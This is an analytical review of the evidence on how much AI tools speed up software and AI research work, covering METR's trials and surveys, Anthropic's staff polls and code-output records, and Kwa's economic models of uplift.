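Suppose a developer at the imaginary company has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours and the other four to one hour. The table shows the average result a perfectly run trial would produce, depending on which tasks the developer submits.

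| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | 36% | 1.56x |
| All but three of the four that AI speeds up most | 28 | 22.6 | 19% | 1.24x |
| Only the six that AI barely speeds up | 24 | 21.6 | 10% | 1.11x |

In every row, random assignment makes a fair comparison among the tasks that the developer submits, but it cannot correct for the tasks left out. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around a biased estimate. Developers who refuse to take part bias the estimate in the same way if AI would have helped them more than it helps those who participate.

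TFD tried to estimate the size of this bias from METR's data. AI cut the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. If half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing from the data, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest observed gains, the overall cut would be about 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. TFD offers this as a rough exercise, not as a best guess. It cannot account for gains larger than any in the sample, such as the 90% cut when a task falls from 20 hours to 2.

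METR believes that its raw figures probably understate the true uplift, though some influences work in the opposite direction. The shift toward tasks that suit AI raises the measured gain above the uplift on old tasks. Some participants also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. People who seldom program by hand may also have become slower at it, a possibility Becker and colleagues had already raised in the first trial. METR judged the changes in tasks and quality to be less severe than the missing developers and tasks. The size of the understatement is unknown, and METR calls its data only very weak evidence about it.

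In METR's forecasting model, the returning developers' result gives a wide range for the share of work automated, from below zero to 38%, even before any allowance for bias.

### Trials reported since mid-2026

METR has since relied on other methods. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modeling. Its *Notes*, which run to November 2026, include no new productivity trial.

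*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent trial closest to AI research. Participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers in machine learning and social science from the papers' code and data, with or without an AI agent. Those with an agent took less than half as long. The true gain was probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished. Suppose four people each finish in two hours without AI, and one more would have needed six. Recording that last person's time as three hours lowers the average from 2.8 hours to 2.2.

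This experiment is better evidence for the forecast than one involving a web server, because researchers have to get other people's code running. But it is small and covers a part of research where the goal is settled in advance, so it provides little evidence about choosing a question or designing a study.

Even recent tools don't always save time. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small comparison on fixed tasks at a robotics company. On the first day, developers using an agent took at least as long on every task as those without AI. In one task, both developers with the agent reached the 30-minute limit without finishing, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes.

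Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used about five. They conclude that coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet justify simple claims that hold in every setting.

### Proposed repairs

METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. More people might agree to give up AI for a week than for months, and researchers could check more closely whether they followed the rules. Paying 57 developers $150 an hour for 40 hours each would cost a manageable $342,000. However, a short trial would miss long projects, and people who depend on agents every day might still decline.

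If researchers chose the tasks and assigned each person to do them with or without AI, developers could not withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. But developers would then be working on unfamiliar code, where METR's first trial suggests that AI helps more. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies that let developers bring their own work as more realistic but much smaller.

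Long tasks would also be expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, paying one person to do a 160-hour task without AI would cost $8,000. The researchers would also have to choose between old and new tasks, since the uplift differs between them.

A third option is to assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could no longer keep particular tasks out of the no-AI group, and researchers could compare each person's total output for a week, which avoids dividing hours between agents. But researchers would need a way to value that output, and developers would have even more reason to refuse, since they might have to give up AI completely.

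Assigning whole developers also makes the estimate less precise, because differences between people no longer cancel out. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 110 participants per study, based on interviews with 16 specialists who run trials of this kind in several fields. Suppose 110 developers are split evenly between working with and without AI, and the logarithm of their working time on the same tasks has a standard deviation of 0.5. If AI had no effect, the 95% interval for the change in working time would run from about −17% to +21%, no matter how many tasks each person did. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many developers.

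Some studies compare two AI tools, so they don't need to find people willing to work without AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent improved productivity but left students with a poorer understanding of their code. A series of such comparisons could track how much each new tool adds to the last one, but not the uplift over using no AI, which METR's forecasting model needs as its starting value.

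Researchers could also compare an AI working alone with a person using the same AI. No one would have to give up the tools, and the result would show more directly than an uplift how much people still contribute. The comparison requires tasks whose results someone can judge reliably, which is difficult in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents carried out all the engineering for two research projects, including hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help from people. Human experts then criticized the work for unclear writing, poorly justified training data and arguing from single examples. If researchers had scored only the engineering, they would have concluded that there was almost nothing left for a person to do.

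## Gains that employees report

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR (2026) found when recruiting for its second trial, but survey respondents only have to imagine doing so. Surveys are also cheap, can cover every part of a job, and are easy to run inside an AI company.

Outside researchers depend most on surveys when a company's staff use a model that few others can test. Anthropic, for example, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In the Redwood Research post on the 4x figure, Greenblatt called Anthropic's survey of its staff about the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

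Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments. This may be partly because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study that collected both self-reported and measured gains from the same people. In that study, METR's own early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

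### How the wording decides the answer

An employee can truthfully give different figures for the same gain. Suppose an employee of the imaginary company benefits from AI as the whole company did in the earlier example. Coding goes four times as fast, other work goes no faster, and the value of the work doubles. The table shows this person's correct answers to four questions like those in METR's survey of technical workers.

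| Question | Truthful answer |
|---|---|
| How many months would you have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's? | 2 |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you? | 3.3 |
| What fraction of last month's value would you have produced without AI? | One half |
| How many times longer would last month's tasks have taken without AI? | 2.5 |

METR asked three questions about value and one about speed. It defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median answer on speed was 3x.

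METR expected the speed figure to be the highest, because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick. It designed two of the value questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but found a meaningful discrepancy. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month. METR also expected people to give a higher number for copies of themselves than for months, because several people have to coordinate, but the answers did not clearly show this.

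Respondents were probably giving a general impression of how much AI helps, and the wording shifted it up or down. This matters for the forecast because METR's formula would turn a 1.4x uplift into 29% of the work automated, and a 2x uplift into 50%.

METR was also surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. In its example, someone spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI gave no help with the other 90% of the week, the speed-up would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, though the website might be worth little. It seems to METR that people commonly think of speed when asked about productivity. If some respondents did this when answering the value questions, their answers would overstate value and narrow the gap.

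### The people who answered METR's survey

The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had 12 years of programming experience but only seven months with AI agents. Most could therefore remember working without agents, so they could imagine the comparison more easily than people who start their careers with agents will.

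METR found its respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, its own staff and their professional networks, and the social network X. About 70% were paid, with an average payment of $200. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts.

With so few replies, a small difference in willingness to answer can greatly change the result. Suppose METR emails 1,000 people, of whom 200 would report a 3x gain and 800 would report 1.2x. If 6% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, METR receives 12 answers of 3x and 8 of 1.2x. The response rate is 2% and the median answer is 3x, although 80% of the people emailed would have said 1.2x. The bias could also lower the reported gain, since people who dislike the tools may be eager to say so. METR says only that those who finish the survey may have thought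 more about the topic or have unusual views on AI.

The sample also provides little evidence about AI companies. METR would like to repeat the survey inside them, where staff may have better tools and do different work.

### Consistency checks

METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness or confusion. Respondents received three points if they claimed to have used AI agents for longer than they had used language models for programming. They also received three if they said that AI made them slower but more valuable, or the reverse, by a wide enough margin. METR removed the 10 of the original 359 respondents who had more than five points. Only about a third had no points. The most common fault was a division of working time that added up to far more than 100%.

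Most of METR's main findings stay the same whether it filters respondents strictly or loosely. The median speed gain is less stable, because small changes in which respondents are included can move it from one common answer to another. Answers to the different value questions correlated moderately.

These checks can identify people who misread a question, but they cannot show that the remaining answers are right. A respondent who overestimates AI's help by half could make the same error in every answer. Respondents could also see that METR was asking about the same thing several times and adjust their answers to match.

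### Three reasons for doubt

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suggests that they lowered their answers because they know its research on overestimated gains. This may have made their answers more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. Alternatively, they may do different work or be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds the most value. METR weakly favors the view that its staff's answers are closer to the truth, but the survey provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

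METR checked the highest answers more directly by looking at the work of the seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. Two had work that METR could see publicly, and it was confident that they had overstated the gain. Two more described their agents as able to do things that did not match METR's experience. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

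Some of the people who told METR that their work was ten times more valuable may have been reporting time saved on tasks, for which a figure above 10x is less surprising. In a separate analysis of coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, METR estimated time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code, though the author believed the staff's true productivity gain was substantially lower.

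METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29% of salary. For a self-employed person whose income equaled the value of their work, that would imply an uplift of 1.4x, because losing AI would cut their income by 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%. The 1.4x figure matches the lowest of the three value medians, but this may be a coincidence. Most respondents are employees, who have less reason to pay for AI because their employers receive most of the benefit. METR did not know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some people offered more than their entire estimated pay, and METR calls the evidence weak.

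### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has published results from at least four surveys of its own employees. One of them, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, covered fewer than 20 people, according to METR. The table converts the results of the other three into uplift over working without AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Best models in use | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff study, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 1.5x on average |
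| Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 16 people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Poll, March 2026 | 130 people in research teams | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4x |

Better models may account for much of this rise. However, Anthropic asked different people different questions each time, so forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from the three results.

Anthropic (2025) found that its employees used Claude in about 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. They estimated from memory that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and gained 20%. The study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered only bands of 20 percentage points for the earlier share of work. It also began by asking for the employee's name, which may have discouraged people from reporting that Claude, their employer's main product, had not helped them.

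Employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If Claude was involved in 60% of all their work, about 16% of everything they did was new in this sense. Suppose an employee's output rose from 100 to 150 units, and 16% of the 150, or 24 units, was new work. The other 126 units would be the sort of work they did before. On these assumptions, the value of the employee's output would rise by 26% if the new work was worthless, and by 50% if it was worth as much per unit as the rest. The study included no question about how much the new work was worth.

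Across almost all types of task, employees reported that using Claude led them, on average, to spend less time and produce more. Some spent more time, often because they had to debug Claude's code or understand code they had not written. Anthropic could not tell from the answers how employees used the time they saved.

Anthropic acknowledged METR's finding that developers had overestimated their gains, but argued that its own employees might have learned which tasks to give Claude. They tended not to give it the kinds of work that had gone badly in METR's trial, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a code base. This is a reasonable explanation for a real gain, but it does not show that the employees estimated the gain correctly. METR's developers could also choose not to use AI on any task where it was allowed, and they still misjudged when it would help.

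Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports estimates from only 16 people, whom Anthropic surveyed to help assess whether the model had crossed a risk threshold. A reader quotes the figures in the comments on the Redwood Research post. The estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without one answer of 700%, the mean would fall to about 115%.

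The same reader compared the mean of 2.52x with the later figure of 4x and concluded that Mythos Preview improved productivity 59% more than Opus 4.6 did. Using the median instead of the mean would give 100%. Neither comparison is sound, because the two groups of employees differed in size and probably in other ways, and Anthropic averaged each group's answers differently.

### The poll behind the 4x figure

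Anthropic first reported the 4x gain in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, and explained its method later that month in section 2.3.5 of its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). It had informally polled employees on Slack, asking them to estimate how much AI had sped up their output over the past week compared with having no AI models. They could choose 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, or 20x and above.

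Anthropic told employees to count only core team projects that they would have worked on with or without AI, and said that a quick estimate was fine. This restriction excludes the dashboards and personal tools that inflate many reports of time saved. If employees followed it, their answers are closer to uplift on old tasks than on new ones. But it also directed their attention to their main projects and away from the rest of their work, such as meetings and hiring.

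Employees chose whether to take part, and Anthropic asked those who had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview to skip the question. Someone who tried the model briefly, found it no help and went back to working by hand would probably have skipped it too, so their answer of 1x would be missing from the results.

The survey did not include 4x as an option. The Anthropic system card for Opus 4.7 describes the figure as a geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms of the answers, converted back into a multiple. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, instead gives around 4x as the median respondent's estimate. The median of 130 answers is usually calculated as the average of the middle two, so it would be exactly 4x only if those were 3x and 5x, with 65 people choosing 3x or less and 65 choosing 5x or more.

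The two averages can differ a lot. Suppose ten people answer 1.5x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 3x, 3x, 5x, 10x, 10x and 20x. Their median is 3x, their geometric mean is 4.1x and their ordinary mean is 5.9x. Anthropic says the answers were widely spread, but without knowing how many people chose each option, readers cannot tell how much the high answers contributed.

### The dispute over the 4x figure

Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55x, not 4x, based on talking to its employees and using its models. He thought that reasonably well-informed employees who had considered the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. In the Redwood Research post, he guessed 1.75x for research engineering alone, and in the comment thread he put the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at around 1.3x. He described his estimate as low-confidence and imprecise. It is an informed opinion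 rather than a measurement, and readers cannot check the conversations behind it.

His criticism of Anthropic's reporting was stronger than his alternative figure. The Mythos Preview system card did not make clear what employees had estimated, how long they had thought about it, or whether the company believed the result. Anthropic has since answered part of this in the Opus 4.7 card, saying that it finds the poll somewhat useful for tracking changes over time but is highly uncertain about the number itself. It does not expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, especially since many employees had moved to different kinds of work as the models improved.

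By June, Anthropic thought the true uplift in March had probably been "somewhat lower" than 4x. It said many respondents might not have considered the biases or the finer points of the definition, and it cited METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains. It still found the general claim plausible, and said that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

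Anthropic's and Greenblatt's figures could both be nearly right, because core work is only part of a job. If AI made employees four times as fast at tasks that used to take 47% of their time and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would give an overall uplift of 1/(0.53 + 0.47/4), or 1.54x, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. An employee who thought only about those tasks would truthfully answer 4x. Nobody has published how Anthropic's employees divide their time, so this calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

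Readers of the Redwood Research post suggested other reasons for a gap. One argued that people who have just received a new model think about the tasks that used to take up their time, and have not yet noticed which tasks now hold them back. The same reader pointed out that many employees can work four times as fast while the company's overall pace depends on a step that AI has not accelerated. Another replied that the company would then move people and money to that step. Greenblatt agreed that bottlenecks reduce the overall gain, but doubted that they were the main reason his figure was so much lower.

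One commenter wanted to discount the poll by the error in METR's early-2025 trial and arrived at a gain of perhaps up to 1.5x. But multiplying 4x by the ratio of measured to believed uplift in that trial gives 2.7x, and that ratio is not a standard correction for other surveys.

Another commenter quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up". The phrase seems to refer to the combined effect on everything that goes into the work, which would be smaller than the effect on employees alone. His estimate is therefore compatible with the 2x median in the Opus 4.6 survey, since doubling labor made research only 23% faster in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example.

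The disagreement makes a large difference to the forecast, since METR's formula would convert an uplift of 1.55x into 35% of the work automated and 4x into 75%. Anthropic considers 4x too high, and the question was about core projects, so a forecaster should not use 4x as the uplift for the whole company. But 1.55x is one person's guess, and the evidence does not rule out 2x or more.

### What to ask, and whom

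METR recommends that AI companies ask employees about value instead of speed, and define value carefully. A company could also ask directly for serial labor acceleration. That question covers all of a team's work, so employees are less likely to answer only about the one task that AI has transformed.

METR would put such questions to managers or to staff who study productivity, because they already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money. A manager can also see when a team produces more code without finishing more projects. Greenblatt would prefer employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they are not representative of the company. However, people who already have a forecast may report an uplift that agrees with it. Asking both groups the same question would show whether their answers differ.

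In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt also suggests that an outside organization run the surveys at several companies so the results are comparable. He wants companies to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and what their leaders believe the figure is. If employers also couldn't see who gave each answer, staff would have less reason to try to please them.

METR's most ambitious proposal is to pay some respondents to give up AI for a month, instead of asking about it only hypothetically. Each person could name the smallest payment they would accept, and the researchers could then draw a price at random. Anyone who had named less than that price would be paid the drawn price and lose access. Someone who would accept $3,000 but asked for $6,000 would miss out if the price drawn were $5,000, so respondents would have a reason not to exaggerate. METR would also ask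 employers what they would accept, since employers receive most of the value.

Finally, METR wants to survey the same people again. They predicted that their value uplift would reach 2.5x by March 2027, and a second survey could compare that prediction with what they report then. Even a close match would show only that they had predicted their own later impressions well.

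## What a rise in code output implies

A company's version-control software records every change to its code, so the company can measure output without asking its employees. In June 2026 Anthropic published a summary of its own records. Engineers merged about the same number of lines per day from 2021 through 2024. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026.

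If code output rose to eight times its old level and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what engineers used to produce. But engineers are probably not typing more code than before. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's work, and that the remaining lines include code generated automatically by other software.

Anthropic also says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate the uplift this rise implies. His note gives his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with it. Only Claude had checked the mathematics.

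### The Cobb-Douglas estimate

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the weight on code, β, is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With M = 8 and half the time spent coding, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. This is an estimate of serial labor acceleration that includes only AI's help with code.

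The half share is a guess that Kwa chose because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The same eightfold rise would give an uplift of 2x if coding took a third of researchers' time and 4x if it took two-thirds. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before 2025.

### Why the elasticity makes little difference

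Kwa also tried the CES function, to see how much the answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. He assumed that researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, which gives two equations:

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Here g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kwa does not know g, so for each elasticity he finds the value of g that would result in eight times as much code, then uses it to calculate the uplift.

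| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time on coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers shift time from coding to that work. They can then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. When the elasticity is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

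The uplift is so stable partly by coincidence. For elasticities near one, moving away from σ = 1 changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}\right](\sigma - 1)$$

With a higher elasticity, the same output implies a smaller coding speed-up (the first term in the brackets), but any given speed-up is more valuable (the second term). These two effects cancel when M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output grew to 20 times its old level, the same equations would give 3.4x for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x for an elasticity of 2, so the method will become less reliable as output rises.

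Kwa can also rule out perfect complements, where the elasticity σ is zero and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, a researcher who used to spend half the day on other work could only double that work and the code that goes with it, so an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Kwa further argues that σ is at least 0.5, because he thinks Anthropic's staff code less than 23 times faster and still spend more than 17% of their time coding.

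This argument depends on researchers writing only as much code as the research needs. One reader of the note pointed out that someone who is confident that code is a poor substitute for other research work could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up some code much more than the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* describes many specific engineering and research tasks that now take 3 to 10 times less human time, and others with much smaller speed-ups. Kwa therefore made a version of his model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He assumed that the two are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code.

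Suppose researchers used to split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines in total, they must write low-stakes code 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. They also shift some time to high-stakes code, because it is now the bottleneck. They end up producing about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code. The combined output is worth 6.2 times as much as before, and taking the square root gives an uplift of 2.49x.

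Kwa gets 2.33x if low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, and 2.66x if it took up 30%. The true uncertainty is wider than this range. Varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 can change the first figure by 11% and the second by 17%, and the cube root is an assumption that nobody has measured.

### Whether the new code is as useful as the old

All of these versions treat a line of code written in 2026 as equivalent to a similar line from before AI. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa found that they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code would give an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

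Data from ten developers using early-2025 models is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. One reader of Kwa's note guessed that AI writes 25% to 66% more lines than people do for the same function, or 50% to 100% more including unnecessary tests and instruction files. Someone replied that the figure could be anywhere from 1.25x to 2.5x and suggested a test. Researchers could collect code written by people and by AI, have an AI delete as many lines as possible from both without changing what the code does, and compare how much remains.

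Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier. This argument is reasonable for growth since late 2025, but it doesn't show how much of the first 2.5-fold rise came from wordier code. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

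Some of the new code may do new things that have little value, as with Cadillac tasks. Other extra work does seem useful. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but this probably overstates their value, since nobody would have made them by hand.

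Code can also be valuable to Anthropic without advancing research. One reader argued that most of the company's additional code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which win customers but do little to improve its models. Another reader, a developer, reported that coding agents let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

Finally, people may spend more time coding because they enjoy it. Suppose the best division of time is still half and half, but researchers now spend 70% of their time on code. They do only 60% as much other work as before, so the uplift falls from 2.83x to the square root of 8 × 0.6, or 2.19x. Measuring how employees spend their time would not show whether they code too much, because spending 70% of it on code would be the best choice if the elasticity were 1.5 instead of 1. In that case, Kwa's model would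 give an uplift of 2.86x.

The table shows how several assumptions change the simple Cobb-Douglas estimate of 2.83x, one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Coding took a third of working time before AI | 2.00x |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 2.09x |
| Researchers spend 70% of their time on code when 50% would be best | 2.19x |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster | 3.22x |

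Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably over 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. He thinks a figure below 2x would require very large effects from wordy code, barely useful code or poor use of time. But moderate effects can combine to bring the uplift below 2x. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and researchers spend 70% of their time on it, the uplift falls to 1.8x.

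Nate Rush, who worked on METR's productivity trials, made a similar objection to a draft of the note. He agreed that a 2x uplift for a single researcher was plausible, but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much based on one measure. Rush suggested that AI might write code that is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x.

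Rush was also more concerned than Kwa about whose code Anthropic had counted. The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise. If eight out of ten engineers produced three times as much code as before and the other two produced 28 times as much, the average rise would be eightfold, but the average uplift would be 2.4x, because the square root grows more slowly than the amount of code.

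Anthropic's records are good evidence that coding has become much faster. They are weaker evidence of how much research has sped up, since plausible assumptions give speedups from about 1.6x to more than 3x. In METR's forecasting model, that range corresponds to 38% to 69% of the work being automated.

### Pull requests at another company

Other companies' records help show whether Anthropic's increase is typical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

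Something other than AI could have caused part of this rise. To allow for that, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate was 1.46x the output for developers using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

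The developers do not seem to have reached the target by dividing their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate code bases) created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The weaker result in older repositories fits the results of METR's early-2025 trial, where developers worked on large, mature projects.

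The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Yet they estimate that lines of code per developer rose only about 2.2-fold, far less than at Anthropic. If developers spend half their working time coding, Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1.5x. Anthropic's staff can use models before their release, so their true gain may be larger, but part of the difference may also come from how the two figures were calculated.

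### Epoch AI's estimates of effort

Counting hours of work instead of lines partly corrects for wordy code. Epoch AI examined pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. Epoch AI told the models that renaming something across 500 lines can be quick, while 60 lines of difficult logic can take a day. It then took the median of the three estimates and added up the daily hours for each of 41 core contributors.

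| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On 8% of the days they contributed code in the second quarter of 2026, engineers produced more than they could have written by hand in 24 hours. The share was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025. That rise is a better guide to the trend than the rise from the first quarter's 2%, which represents only two days of work.

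These shares are hard to convert into an uplift. On three-quarters of the days, the merged code represented less than 12 hours of unassisted work, but the engineers may have spent much of those days on something else. The three models' estimates of the work also differed, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request. The results are evidence that coding has recently accelerated, but they don't show how much more valuable the engineers' work became.

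### Where output is lost before release

Users benefit from software only when someone releases it, and releasing it takes more than writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this process using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been active a year earlier. The table combines their estimates for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while a developer supervises, and agents that work on their own.

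| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The totals add together gains from different groups of developers, so they do not describe any one group's gains. The figure for releases also excludes autonomous agents, since these cannot release software directly. Even so, lines of code rose much more than releases within single generations of tools. Autocomplete, for example, raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

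Verbose code might explain the largest figures, but it does not directly affect the number of commits or releases. The same decline appears with autocomplete, where developers accept or reject each suggestion. If AI encouraged people to split their work into smaller pull requests, the gains at later stages would be overstated, and the true losses would be larger.

Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a chain of CES functions. At each stage, a developer has to combine the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as checking changes or deciding what to release. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

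$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where θ is the weight of the previous stage's output. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The 3.28-fold rise in lines then becomes a 1.54-fold rise in files, a 1.30-fold rise in commits and, after three more stages, a 1.09-fold rise in releases. With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%.

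The agents did better than this, raising releases by 20% among developers who supervised them. Demirer and colleagues suggest that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, so the limit would rise as AI takes over more stages. The calculation is also too pessimistic because it assumes that developers do not spend the time they save on the stages that hold them back.

The elasticity of 0.25 is below Kwa's minimum of 0.5, but the two estimates describe different things. Kwa's elasticity is between code and the rest of a researcher's work, while Demirer and colleagues' is between one stage of software production and the effort needed at the next. Theirs also comes entirely from autocomplete, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. If 0.25 were used in Kwa's model anyway, it would mean that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times faster and took up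 less than 2% of employees' time.

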